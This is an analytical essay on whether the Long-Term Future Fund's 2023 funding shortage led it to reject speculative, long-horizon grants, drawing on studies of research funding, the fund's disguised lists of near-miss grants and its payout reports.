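Having more specialists in AI safety probably helped technical proposals that a generalist could not follow. Zhang wanted the next chair to know alignment research in depth, above any other subject, and warned against letting mediocre scientists or people without technical training choose research directions. But specialists have favourite approaches, and most of the guest managers worked on AI governance, standards or visible failures of AI systems rather than on abstract theory. Larsen's background in alignment research may have partly offset this.

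Biosecurity had no such specialist. Zhang would have preferred to rely less on outside advisers when evaluating a $17,000 grant for research on the security risks of new biotechnology. The grant went ahead, so the lack of an expert did not rule out risky work in the field. A commenter with some experience of research on airborne disease complained that effective altruists tended to consult people who shared their values rather than the leading experts. The commenter had seen a few examples but did not know how common the problem was.

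Linch and calebp expected the separation from Open Philanthropy to make the fund slightly less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes, but not to change its outlook much. Parikh expected to make some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy, but told a reader that the fund would not choose grants in order to oppose its views. Greater independence should have favoured unusual proposals, since managers would have less reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy's staff would approve. However, the match depended on the funds continuing to operate broadly as before, which gave the managers a reason to avoid abrupt changes until they had claimed the money.

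The managers had not agreed on a direction. In its advertisement for a new chair, the Long-Term Future Fund admitted to "significant strategic confusion" about whether to concentrate on AI, how much to value independent research and retraining, and whether to call itself longtermist or focus on catastrophes in the near and medium term. It wanted the new chair to resist pressure toward short-term goals while also raising money and making the fund attractive to donors.

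## What theory and studies of research funding predict

A funding shortage can raise or lower the share of a fund's grants that are speculative, depending on how widely the managers' scores vary and whether the shortage makes the managers more cautious.

### Raising the bar without becoming more cautious

Suppose a funder ranks projects by estimated expected value (the benefit if a project succeeds, multiplied by its chance of success) per dollar, and pays for them in that order until the money runs out. Two projects cost $10,000 each. One has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and the other is certain to produce 4. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so when the budget shrinks, the funder drops the certain project before the speculative one.

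Many speculative projects also score badly, so the effect on the mix depends on how many projects of each kind score just above the old bar and how many score far above it. In the table's example, a fund receives equal numbers of safe and speculative applications, and the scores of each kind follow a bell curve. The safe ones average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two-thirds score between 2.1 and 2.7. The speculative ones average only 2.2 but have a standard deviation of 0.8, because some look hopeless and others look superb. The bars in the table are the LTFF's, and the other numbers are invented.

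| Funding bar | Safe applications funded | Speculative applications funded (spread 0.8) | Speculative share of grants | Speculative applications funded (spread 0.3) | Speculative share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91% | 60% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 35% | 49% | 16% | 30% |
| 2.9 | 5% | 19% | 80% | 1% | 17% |

With the wide spread, raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.9 doubles the speculative share of grants from 40% to 80%, because the new bar is 1.67 standard deviations above the average safe score but less than one above the average speculative score. Very few safe applications score that high. The fund still rejects about 68 of every 100 speculative applications it would have accepted before, and someone who looked only at those rejections might well conclude that it had become more risk-averse.

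The last two columns show the opposite result. Suppose several reviewers score each application, and they agree about the safe ones but not the speculative ones. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another dislikes gets a middling average. If averaging shrinks the speculative spread to 0.3, the speculative applications have a lower average than the safe ones and no longer have a long upper tail to make up for it, so their share of grants falls from 45% to 17%.

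If reviewers' opinions of a speculative proposal are independent, the spread of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers, so reducing it from 0.8 to 0.3 takes about seven reviewers. With two reviewers, the spread would be 0.57, and the speculative share would still rise as the bar went up, to 69%. With three, the spread would be 0.46 and the share would rise to 58%. The share would stay the same at a spread of about 0.39, which takes roughly four reviewers. Two or three managers typically scored an LTFF application, and they leaned toward proposals with one strong supporter, so averaging alone probably didn't turn the fund toward safe grants.

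But a single careful manager could have the same effect as the seven reviewers. A manager who can't tell which of ten theoretical proposals is the good one, and who scores honestly, will give each a score close to the average of all ten. The spread of 0.8 rests on the assumption that managers can tell the superb proposals from the hopeless ones. If the real merits of speculative proposals vary by only 0.3 and the rest of the spread is guesswork, a proposal that scores 3.5 has an expected merit of about 2.4, and a manager who knew this would reject it at a bar of 2.5.

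A higher bar should therefore favor projects that managers can judge, even ones that will probably fail, such as a well-drafted comment on a regulation, over projects that nobody can judge. The calculation gives no reason to expect long-horizon grants to fare differently because of their horizon alone, unless managers give less weight to benefits that arrive late.

### Reasons to become more cautious

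Real grantmakers may also judge applications differently when money is short, partly because failures become more awkward. If each speculative grant has a 5% chance of a great success, a fund that makes 100 of them has a 99% chance of at least one, while a fund that can afford only 20 has a 64% chance. The expected benefit per dollar is the same, but the smaller fund is much more likely to have no great success to show its donors.

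Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, argue that panelists who fear for a programme's future support focus on what could go wrong and choose work that looks feasible. They also point out that highly novel papers take longer to collect citations, which puts them at a disadvantage with funders who want quick results. This would especially hurt slow projects, even those very likely to succeed. Franzoni and Veugelers write mostly about public agencies, which answer to governments. The LTFF's managers didn't know who some of their donors were, but they published reports on their grants and in 2023 had to persuade individuals to donate, so they had some reason to want successes they could describe.

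Lack of time is another reason a funder might make fewer speculative grants, and Kagan thought it had already made the LTFF less ambitious. In *Evaluating Novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) studied all 556 applications for research money that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. The researchers rated a proposal's novelty by counting its pairs of technical keywords that had never appeared together in the firm's directory of staff expertise. Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to moderately novel proposals and a smaller share to the roughly 39% that were more novel. Panels with more to read were less willing to fund novel work.

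This setting is closer to the LTFF's than most. The average project funded in 2008 got less than $25,000, and the panel members were senior staff with other jobs. But they were choosing work that their own firm could use, and some of what they rejected as too novel may have been irrelevant to its business. The LTFF's workload also jumped after FTX collapsed, months before its own cash ran low. If overwork made the managers cautious, the change should have begun in late 2022, and more money without more managers would not have reversed it.

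Scarcity also makes each decision matter more, but the higher bar for funding already accounts for this. A manager who raises the bar and also demands more certainty counts the same scarcity twice. This mistake is easy to make, and a manager who dreads wasting scarce money may make it willingly.

### How reviewers treat novel and risky proposals

Economists have studied caution among research funders for years, mainly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of the life sciences. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) opens with the trouble that pioneers of mRNA drugs had getting support, and reviews evidence that funders are biased against risky research. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) acknowledge two weaknesses in this evidence. Outside researchers can see only the proposals that the NIH funded, and they use substitutes for risk, such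 as novelty, because nobody can measure it directly.

One way around the first problem is to run a grant competition. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran one at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 faculty members, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

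After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. In an earlier working paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues expressed the penalty as a loss of 4.5 percentile places per standard deviation of novelty.

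I would not put much weight on the exact size of the novelty penalty. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for proposals from inside the university, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the penalty was a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

Scores for the most novel proposals in the competition were no more spread out than scores for the others. If the same was true of speculative applications to the LTFF, and these also had a lower average, the narrow columns of the table in the worked example are the better guide and a rising bar would have favoured safe work. The competition resembled the LTFF in some ways, with short proposals from individuals and first-stage prizes of $2,500. But the LTFF's managers knew who the applicants were and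 could ask for references, which may have helped them pick out the strange proposals that deserved a high score.

Other experiments suggest that negative information about a proposal affects reviewers more than positive information. Lane and colleagues ran two field experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, showing evaluators scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, cite this work to suggest that low scores from colleagues may lower an evaluator's own score more than high scores raise it. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that the risks mentioned in the comments predicted scores better than the strengths did.

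At the LTFF, managers could read an application's existing evaluation before adding their own scores, so a sceptical first opinion could have had this effect. The rule of thumb in favour of one excited manager worked against this effect. It resembles the "golden ticket" that some foundations give each panelist to fund one proposal over everyone else's objections. Franzoni and Veugelers describe simulations suggesting that golden tickets help novel proposals.

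The closest thing to a study of a private funder comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues examined ten years of its applications, including rejected ones, and Franzoni and Veugelers summarise their results. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after panel discussion, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals on average, so this was a relative reduction of 7–9%.

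No government oversaw the foundation, so political pressure can't be the whole explanation for caution. But the penalty for novel proposals arose around the panel meetings, where members had to agree on a list. The LTFF had no equivalent for most of its grants, and by 2023 its managers hardly discussed them. If group discussion hurt novel proposals in Denmark, the LTFF was less exposed to that effect.

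Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk separately from novelty. They followed 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015 and checked whether the scientist won a renewal, which happened 45% of the time. They measured risk in four ways using the papers from the first period, including the citation gap between the most and least cited paper and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. Depending on the measure, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth.

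Novel grants, those that used newer combinations of ideas, were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky ones were less likely. Faculty in the medical school experiment, which seems to conflict with this result, were judging untested ideas, while the NIH's reviewers could see what a novel project had already produced. Many LTFF applicants had untested ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty for risk was generally larger for new investigators, which is a bad sign for a fund whose applicants often had little track record.

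Some of the penalty may be deserved, because risky projects can also be bad ones. But among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally produced papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if the NIH had set a higher bar for risky work than for safe work.

### Whether scarcity makes reviewers more cautious

Francis Collins, who directed the NIH from 2009 to 2021, said that the agency's tendency toward conservatism "invariably worsens when funding is very tight." *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested this claim with biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants.

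In the first experiment by Carson and colleagues, 313 scientists ranked real project summaries with invented review scores. The scientists mostly preferred projects with high averages. When two projects had the same average, they tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about, especially if it was close to their own field. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a 9-point scale, in return for one more unit of variance. Scientists far from a project's field gave almost no weight to disagreement. Ranking projects by the preferences of scientists closer to the field, instead of by average score, would change about 10% of funding decisions. So relying on averages disadvantages disputed projects, but the effect is much smaller than the reversal in the worked example.

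In the second experiment, another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten. Carson and colleagues then told them that the budget had shrunk and asked which of the four they would drop. The scientists tended to drop projects with low average scores and projects with more disagreement among reviewers, though the average mattered about five times as much. When asked to choose a fifth project in case the budget grew instead, they showed no preference for disputed projects. If grantmakers behave like this, restoring a fund's budget will not by itself bring back the disputed projects it dropped.

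This is the most direct evidence that people become more cautious when money is scarce, but it is weak. The effect was barely statistically significant, and the projects that people dropped were not clearly more disputed than the six they had rejected at the start. No real money was involved, and only about 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted finished either experiment. The LTFF's managers faced a much larger cut than one project in four, which could have made them far more cautious than these scientists. But they had chosen hits-based giving as a policy and could remind each other of it.

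The NIH's history doesn't support Collins very well. Competition for its main grants increased over the 35 years that Azoulay and Greenblatt studied, but the penalty for risk stayed about the same. They advise caution about this trend because the NIH's policies also changed.

Funders can also be cautious when they have plenty of money. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme officers fund high-risk research without outside review. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the grants were very successful at producing transformative science, but the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available. Like LTFF managers, the officers had wide discretion and a mandate to take risks. If the LTFF made cautious choices in the summer of 2023, it may have made them in 2021 as well, before the shortage.

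Applicants may also change what they propose. Franzoni and Veugelers report that early-career scientists who failed to win money from the European Research Council, and could still reapply, became less likely to produce highly novel papers than those who had succeeded. The unsuccessful scientists seem to have concluded that safer topics would improve their chances next time. Someone who read in August 2023 that the LTFF was nearly out of money might similarly have asked for a stipend for conventional work, or not applied at all. The fund's grants would then have become safer even if its managers had judged applications as before.

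## The fund's lists of grants near the cut-off

The most direct evidence of which grants a smaller budget cuts is three lists of disguised grants that the LTFF published, mainly for donors. Zhang and Parikh wrote the first in August 2023, during the worst of the shortage. In November 2023 Parikh listed ten applications that the fund had narrowly rejected, and a year later Zhang listed nine borderline decisions.

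### How Zhang and Parikh made the first list

For the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. Parikh then added up their costs from the top down and sorted them into five groups by how large a budget the fund would need to reach them. The first group held the applications the fund could afford with $100,000 over six months, and the others held those it could add with $1M, $5M, $7.5M and $10M. The two managers picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and merged them into 20 fictional grants.

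Only some of these groups are relevant to the shortage. The first rise in the bar, after FTX collapsed, had already excluded the $7.5M group, so the cause there was the field-wide loss of money. The LTFF's own lack of cash threatened the $5M group, and donors had funded about half of that group by mid-September. The fund had never lowered its bar to the $10M level.

The sample covers the smallest share of applications in the range where the fund's shortage did harm. The three examples at the $100,000 level cost $99,000 in total, so they probably make up nearly all of that group. The $5M group was worth about $4 million, or more than 100 applications at the fund's average of $34,600 per grant, and Zhang and Parikh gave five examples.

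They also applied all five budgets to a single set of scores, most of which probably dated from before the bar rose above 2.5. The list can therefore show what happens when managers raise the bar but score applications as before. Testing whether the shortage made them score speculative projects more harshly would require scores for similar applications from before and during the shortage.

### Twenty grants at five budgets

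In the table below, a short payoff means benefits within about two years, a medium one within about five, and a long one later than that. The odds are the chance that the project does what the applicant intended, which is a much lower standard than preventing a catastrophe. A strong record means good results in similar work, a fair one means related training or experience, and a weak one means the applicant is junior or an earlier grant led to little. These ratings are rough because most of the descriptions are only one sentence long.

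| Budget | Fictional grant | Payoff | Odds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Senior contractor at an AI safety institution, $40,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| $100,000 | Theoretical computer scientist studying how AI models fail, $55,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Strong |
| $100,000 | Expert's three-week visit to a biosecurity organisation, $4,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| $1M | Consultant advising a think tank's new existential risk division, $50,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
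| $1M | Research manager's sabbatical, possibly leading to digital sentience, $32,000 | Long | Uncertain | Fair |
| $1M | Physics PhD student moving into AI safety, $7,500 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| $1M | New approach to interpretability, $120,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| $5M | Recent graduate working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 | Short | Good | Fair |
| $5M | Paper on antitrust law and AI safety, $2,500 | Short | Good | Fair |
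| $5M | Spanish translation of a blog series, $15,000 | Medium | Good | Not stated |
| $5M | Cybersecurity PhD graduate learning about AI safety, $50 an hour | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| $5M | Materials engineers attending a biosecurity conference, $15,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| $7.5M | Project management workshop, $10,000 | Short | Good | Fair |
| $7.5M | Communications training arranged by a junior researcher, $58,000 | Short | Good | Weak |
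| $7.5M | Move into agent foundations, $85,000 | Long | Low | Weak |
| $7.5M | Human ratings for a study of fine-tuning methods, $11,000 | Short | Good | Not stated |
| $10M | Junior software engineer continuing alignment research, $40,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Weak |
| $10M | Master's degree in philosophy, $12,000 | Long | Uncertain | Weak |
| $10M | Travel to present a paper, $2,000 | Short | Good | Fair |
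| $10M | Master's degree in conflict and security, $75,000 | Long | Uncertain | Not stated |

A smaller budget would clearly still have left some risky projects. Nine of the 20 examples had good odds, and four of those nine were in the two lowest groups. The project management workshop would almost certainly have taken place, as would the trip to present a paper, which the managers did not consider particularly impactful. At the $1M level, however, all four examples were uncertain. This fits the earlier worked example, in which speculative applications had a wide spread of scores.

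But counting grants gives the small ones too much weight. A commenter on the post calculated that 5% of the LTFF's grants were for about $2,000 or less and 5% were for about $169,000 or more, and suggested that larger grants should have had a larger chance of selection, because donors care about what each dollar buys. Nine of the 19 examples with a fixed price cost $15,000 or less, and together they account for only 11% of the money. At the $7.5M level, the move into agent foundations (mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed systems are) is one example in four but accounts for more than half of the cost. In dollars, the first rise in the bar removed about as much speculative work as safe work from this small sample.

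Long-horizon grants did somewhat worse, with three of the four in the two lowest groups. A random ranking would put at least three there about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a disadvantage. Two of the three were at the $10M level, so far below the bar that their scores were imprecise. One manager commented on the post that they usually gave a low but positive score to a grant they thought slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them, while another gave such grants a negative score. A low rank could therefore mean that a project would do either a little good or a little harm.

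The example of the theoretical computer scientist at the $100,000 level is better evidence that the managers valued independent research by someone with excellent references than that they would protect theory on a tiny budget. The applicant would work alone for a year, looking for new ways in which existing AI models go wrong, and findings of that kind can be useful quite soon. A project's subject could also count against it at that level, as the Long-Term Future Fund noted that some managers and advisers would not have funded any biosecurity project on such a small budget.

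Digital sentience, the question of whether digital minds could have experiences, is a better test of how the fund treated long-horizon work. The applicant at the $1M level, a former research manager at an effective altruism organisation, wanted four months to deal with a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research, "possibly in digital sentience". The managers may have been backing the person and cared little about the subject. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023), one manager thought that work on digital sentience could compete with AI safety grants if the funding bar came down. This suggests most such proposals could not compete at the time.

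### Unproven people and unproven ideas

The agent foundations applicant had a PhD in computer science and had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, but hadn't produced substantial results. A fund manager could have turned this person down without being prejudiced against agent foundations. The applicant had a worse record than the research manager on sabbatical, proposed a different subject and asked for more than twice as much money, so the two examples can't show which of these differences mattered.

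Across the whole list, the applicants' records match the order better than the horizons do. All three applicants with strong records are at the $100,000 level, and all four with weak records are at the $7.5M and $10M levels. By chance, all four weak records would land at those two levels only about once in 70 times. Zhang and Parikh also wrote that an applicant's quality and fit with the project significantly influenced the scores.

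However, the match is partly due to how Zhang described the grants. Zhang knew each grant's level when describing it, and used words such as "vital" and "highly-recommended" only at the top. The managers were also trying to raise enough money to fund the $5M level, and Linch and calebp directed donors to those examples in their appeal. The managers therefore had much more reason to make grants at that level sound attractive than grants below it. Picking applications at random limited this bias but could not remove it, because Zhang still had to condense each one into a sentence.

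The order may also reflect how directly each grant would reduce a risk. The translation, the conference, the workshop and the communications training would all work through other people, and none of them made the top two groups. In the September session, a manager observed that colleagues disagreed more about grants with an indirect path to impact, including some outreach, forecasting and governance work. Disagreement pulls averages toward the middle, and Zhang and Parikh warned that the final ranking probably did not represent any one manager's views very well.

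Zhang also described a common kind of applicant near the bar, a student or recent graduate of an Ivy League or comparable university whose proposal the managers did not find especially compelling. This person might want 6–12 months' pay for a project that excited a well-known mentor but not the LTFF. Others wanted to take an introductory course in AI safety, or to read and think about which catastrophic risks were most pressing before changing careers. They had usually shown some interest, for example by joining a local effective altruism group, and seemed more able than average, but nothing about them was exceptional. Zhang would have thought better of them if they had shown more dedication, a better record or signs of unusual talent, and worse of them if they had shown signs of dishonesty or reckless behaviour.

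Zhang guessed that the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. If so, the fund would have accepted it before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards, though the fund's own money did not run short until several months later.

These grants were also speculative. According to one manager in Linch's question session, the main expected benefit of many such grants was the chance that the recipient would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work the grant paid for. The same manager guessed that a researcher who was only just worth funding contributed as much as $1–2 million in donations would in 2028. A decent number of researchers might be worth ten times that, and a very few a hundred times. On those figures, a graduate with a 2% chance of being in the top group would be worth twice as much as the barely fundable researcher,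 even if every other outcome were worthless.

Explaining the rejections by applicants' records is therefore compatible with the idea that tight budgets squeeze out speculative work. A funder who insists on good records gives up bets on unknown people, some of whom would have done exceptional work. The list suggests that a higher bar ruled out many such bets, whatever the subject. That could happen without the managers becoming more cautious, because they had already given these applicants middling scores.

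### Narrow rejections in late 2023

By 15 November 2023 the managers had a clearer idea of how much they could spend each month, so Parikh could replace the five levels with a single list of near misses. Each of the ten examples from the Long-Term Future Fund combined one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. Parikh chose some of the most promising rejections, so they are not typical of what the fund turned down. The next table uses the same rating method as before for these ten examples and for the nine borderline decisions that the fund described in November 2024.

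| List | Fictional grant | Payoff | Odds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alignment of a chess-playing language model, $25,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| 2023 | Australia's resilience to a northern nuclear war, $25,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| 2023 | Software engineer moving into AI safety, $50,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
| 2023 | Exploring AI policy work in Washington, $40,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Weak |
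| 2023 | End of a PhD on reward learning and learning theory, $100,000 | Long | Uncertain | Strong |
| 2023 | Independent theoretical alignment research, $130,000 | Long | Uncertain | Fair |
| 2023 | Report urging investors to press for AI safety, $30,000 | Short | Uncertain | Strong |
| 2023 | Lie detectors for language models, $50,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Strong |
| 2023 | Paper on how AI models learn social norms, $7,000 | Medium | Good | Fair |
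| 2023 | Immigration lawyer for an AI policy specialist, $10,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Detecting deception in language models, $60,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Strong |
| 2024 | Standards for screening DNA orders, $105,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Finishing a book on AI and international law, $25,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Study of coalitions in AI governance, $40,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Fair |
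| 2024 | Year of a PhD on biotechnology risks, $40,000 | Medium | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Benchmark for goal-directed behaviour, $65,000 | Short | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs, $6,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Strong |
| 2024 | AI safety community in Southeast Asia, $50,000 | Medium | Good | Strong |
| 2024 | Three-year PhD on predicting AI behaviour, $175,000 | Medium | Uncertain | Strong |

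Seven of the ten grants from 2023 were uncertain, and two were long-horizon projects based on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some researchers use to study how neural networks learn. One applicant, who had a notable background in theoretical research, wanted 16 months to finish a PhD after moving from the original topic toward alignment. The other, an independent researcher who had written several well-received posts, wanted a year to combine the theory with questions such as reflective stability, roughly whether an AI system would keep its values after thinking them over.

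This is better evidence of a problem for theory than anything in the August list, because poor records can't explain these rejections. The managers also narrowly voted against a similarly disguised $50,000 request to apply theoretical ideas about agency to existing models. That applicant had an impressive theoretical record and a very strong recommendation from an expert the managers respected. They turned down another request, for only $5,000, partly because they doubted that the research problem was tractable. It came from a mathematical physics graduate whose record they thought very strong.

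Price may partly explain this. The two projects on singular learning theory were the most expensive on Parikh's list and made up $230,000 of its $467,000. A 20% cut to the larger one would have saved $26,000, more than the whole cost of the Australian study. When a commenter asked whether the fund ever offered applicants less than they requested, a manager replied that it did so fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive.

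Some safe projects from good applicants also missed the bar. The Australian study came from a former academic with several published papers, and Parikh called the research problems "unusually tractable". The policy specialist already had informal job offers from the US government and needed a lawyer's help to get a green card. Parikh commented that the grants just above the bar looked much like those just below it, so the fund may well have accepted some theoretical projects too. Two theoretical projects among ten near misses would be evidence of bias only if theory made up a smaller share of the accepted grants, after allowing for application quality.

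The list shows how much the managers expected of previous grantees. The researcher working on lie detectors had completed an earlier LTFF grant with fairly successful results, though not in the top 5% of the previous year's output, and still fell below the cut-off. In August, Zhang and Parikh had judged that the agent foundations applicant, whose earlier grant had produced nothing substantial, would have passed at the old bar of 2.0.

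Parikh was also seriously considering a study of what larger, more established organisations would do with extra money, to decide whether the fund should start giving to them instead of concentrating on small projects. Such grants would take less work per dollar to evaluate. That change would have affected unknown applicants, whatever they wanted to work on, far more than any rise in the bar.

### Borderline decisions in 2024

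None of the nine examples from 2024 would take a long time to pay off, and eight of the applicants had strong records. The person working on DNA screening, for instance, had already persuaded international groups to adopt proposed guidelines. The organisers in Southeast Asia had expanded their community from 20 members to more than 250. Five of the nine projects had good odds of success, compared with three of the ten in 2023. But if both lists were random samples from the same pool, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time.

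Parikh's list consisted entirely of rejections, whereas Zhang described the later examples as grants that the fund had narrowly rejected or accepted, without saying which were which. A commenter complained about this and was unsure whether the fund had rejected them all. Zhang also wrote much more about the applicants than in August 2023, which makes their records look better by comparison.

Some of the improvement was probably real. In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* described a shift over the previous year or two from people just starting out toward people in mid-career or with some training. It also said that training programmes and courses had begun to take on more of the preparation of beginners. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund, many with competitive proposals. That shift would probably have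 led to stronger applicants near the bar even if the managers were no more cautious than before.

Slow theoretical research could be missing from the 2024 list because it scored well above the bar, because it scored well below it, or because few people proposed it. The managers received very few applications on some subjects. In 2023 Zhang could not remember any about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered. The closest Zhang could recall were a few esoteric uses of decision theory.

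The lists may have changed what people applied for. Zhang and Parikh asked applicants not to imitate the examples at the higher levels, and Parikh worried that publishing the near misses would discourage promising projects. A software developer commented on the August post that it had made them somewhat more inclined to think that funding their own work was a bad idea.

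## Grants made before and during the shortage

The disguised examples describe applications near the cut-off. The main sources on the grants the LTFF actually made are its two payout reports, which give the amount and purpose of the grant for most recipients. The first, by Bergal and colleagues, covers January 2022 to April 2023, when funding was mostly plentiful. The second, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024, which includes the worst of the shortage and most of the recovery.

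### Fewer grants of about the same average size

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Median published grant | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Accepted after desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted out of all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |

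The fund's monthly spending fell by 36% and its monthly number of grants by 37%, so the average grant stayed almost the same size. On the whole, the managers saved money by making fewer grants rather than smaller ones. The average doesn't show whether they still funded the same kinds of work, or whether a given applicant would have received as much as before.

The median grant rose by two-thirds, partly because small grants became rarer. Grants of $10,000 or less fell from 38% of the published grants to 30%. Grants of $100,000 or more also fell, from 10% to 7%, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

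The LTFF was still spending more than it did two years earlier. In the second half of 2021 it gave about $2.08 million to 34 grantees, or $347,000 a month, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*. It accepted 54% of applications in that period, excluding desk rejections, so the first column of the table is fairly normal for the fund, unlike the second.

The two acceptance rates together imply that managers desk-rejected about 25% of applications in the first period and 19% in the second, so the additional rejections came after a full review. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first rise in the bar would have ruled out 28% of earlier grants. This explains only part of the change, since cutting a 50% acceptance rate by 28% gives 36%.

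An increase in applications doesn't explain the rest of the drop. The fund decided on 825 applications in the second period, or 75 a month, compared with the 69 a month it received in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. But the first period's acceptance rates may be too high. At those monthly numbers, about 1,190 applications arrived, and 327 grants would be 28% of them, not 37.4%. Perhaps Bergal and colleagues left out applications that were undecided or withdrawn. Dividing grants paid by applications gives a smaller but still large drop, from 28% to 17%.

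### What kinds of work the fund paid for

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lets readers filter grants by fund, date, recipient and amount, but not by subject. The next table sorts the published grants by their descriptions, which are mostly a sentence long. Each grant goes into the first of these categories that fits:

1. Biosecurity, including study and travel.
2. Upskilling: courses, degrees below a PhD, building skills, and testing or changing a career.
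3. Community and field-building: programmes, events, outreach and support for other people.
4. Governance and policy.
5. Research on AI safety, split into conceptual work (mathematics and theory about agency, goals, values or optimisation), interpretability (examining the inside of neural networks) and other technical work. If a description names two kinds, the first one counts.
6. Everything else.

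| Type of work | Grants, first period | Share of money | Grants, second period | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual research | 23 (9%) | 13% | 10 (8%) | 11% |
| Interpretability | 13 (5%) | 9% | 27 (21%) | 24% |
| Other technical AI safety | 58 (22%) | 18% | 26 (20%) | 21% |
| Governance and policy | 14 (5%) | 6% | 9 (7%) | 4% |
| Upskilling | 61 (23%) | 13% | 23 (18%) | 13% |
| Community and field-building | 48 (18%) | 28% | 15 (12%) | 20% |
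| Biosecurity | 16 (6%) | 3% | 8 (6%) | 3% |
| Everything else | 28 (11%) | 11% | 10 (8%) | 5% |
| Total | 261 | $10.0 million | 128 | $4.9 million |

Conceptual research, the category closest to the usual idea of speculative, long-horizon work, received almost the same share of a smaller budget. Interpretability's share of grants quadrupled. Upskilling's share of grants fell, but its share of the money did not, because the average upskilling grant rose from about $21,000 to $27,000.

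The result for conceptual research depends on Wentworth's grants and on which work counts as conceptual. Wentworth received $200,000 in January 2024 for more work on natural abstractions, which was 37% of the money for conceptual research in the second period. Without Wentworth's grants in either period, the share of money falls from 11% to 7%. The table also counts formal work on modularity (how neural networks divide into parts) and on singular learning theory as conceptual, although both could count as interpretability. Moving them leaves 19 conceptual grants in the first period and 5 in the second, or 7% and 4%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Adding study grants and workshops on theoretical subjects gives 11% and 9%.

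Vague descriptions are a bigger problem. For about 30 of the 58 grants for other technical work in the first period, the description gives little more than "AI safety research", while almost all of those in the second period name a project. Even if all the vague grants were for interpretability, that field's share in the first period would have been about 17%, still below the 21% it reached later. But if half were for theory, conceptual research's share would have roughly halved, from a starting point of around 15%.

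Unpublished grants add to the doubt. In the first period, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Those grants totaled $1.41 million. In the second period, 13 grantees made the same request, for grants totaling about $530,000. The first list is also 14 entries shorter than it should be, perhaps because some entries cover several people.

The missing grants probably include some for governance work. A commenter asked why the second list contained so little of it, and the fund replied that it received few such applications because established organisations could take on many of the junior people in that field. It also said that the association with effective altruism made some policy grants awkward to publicise.

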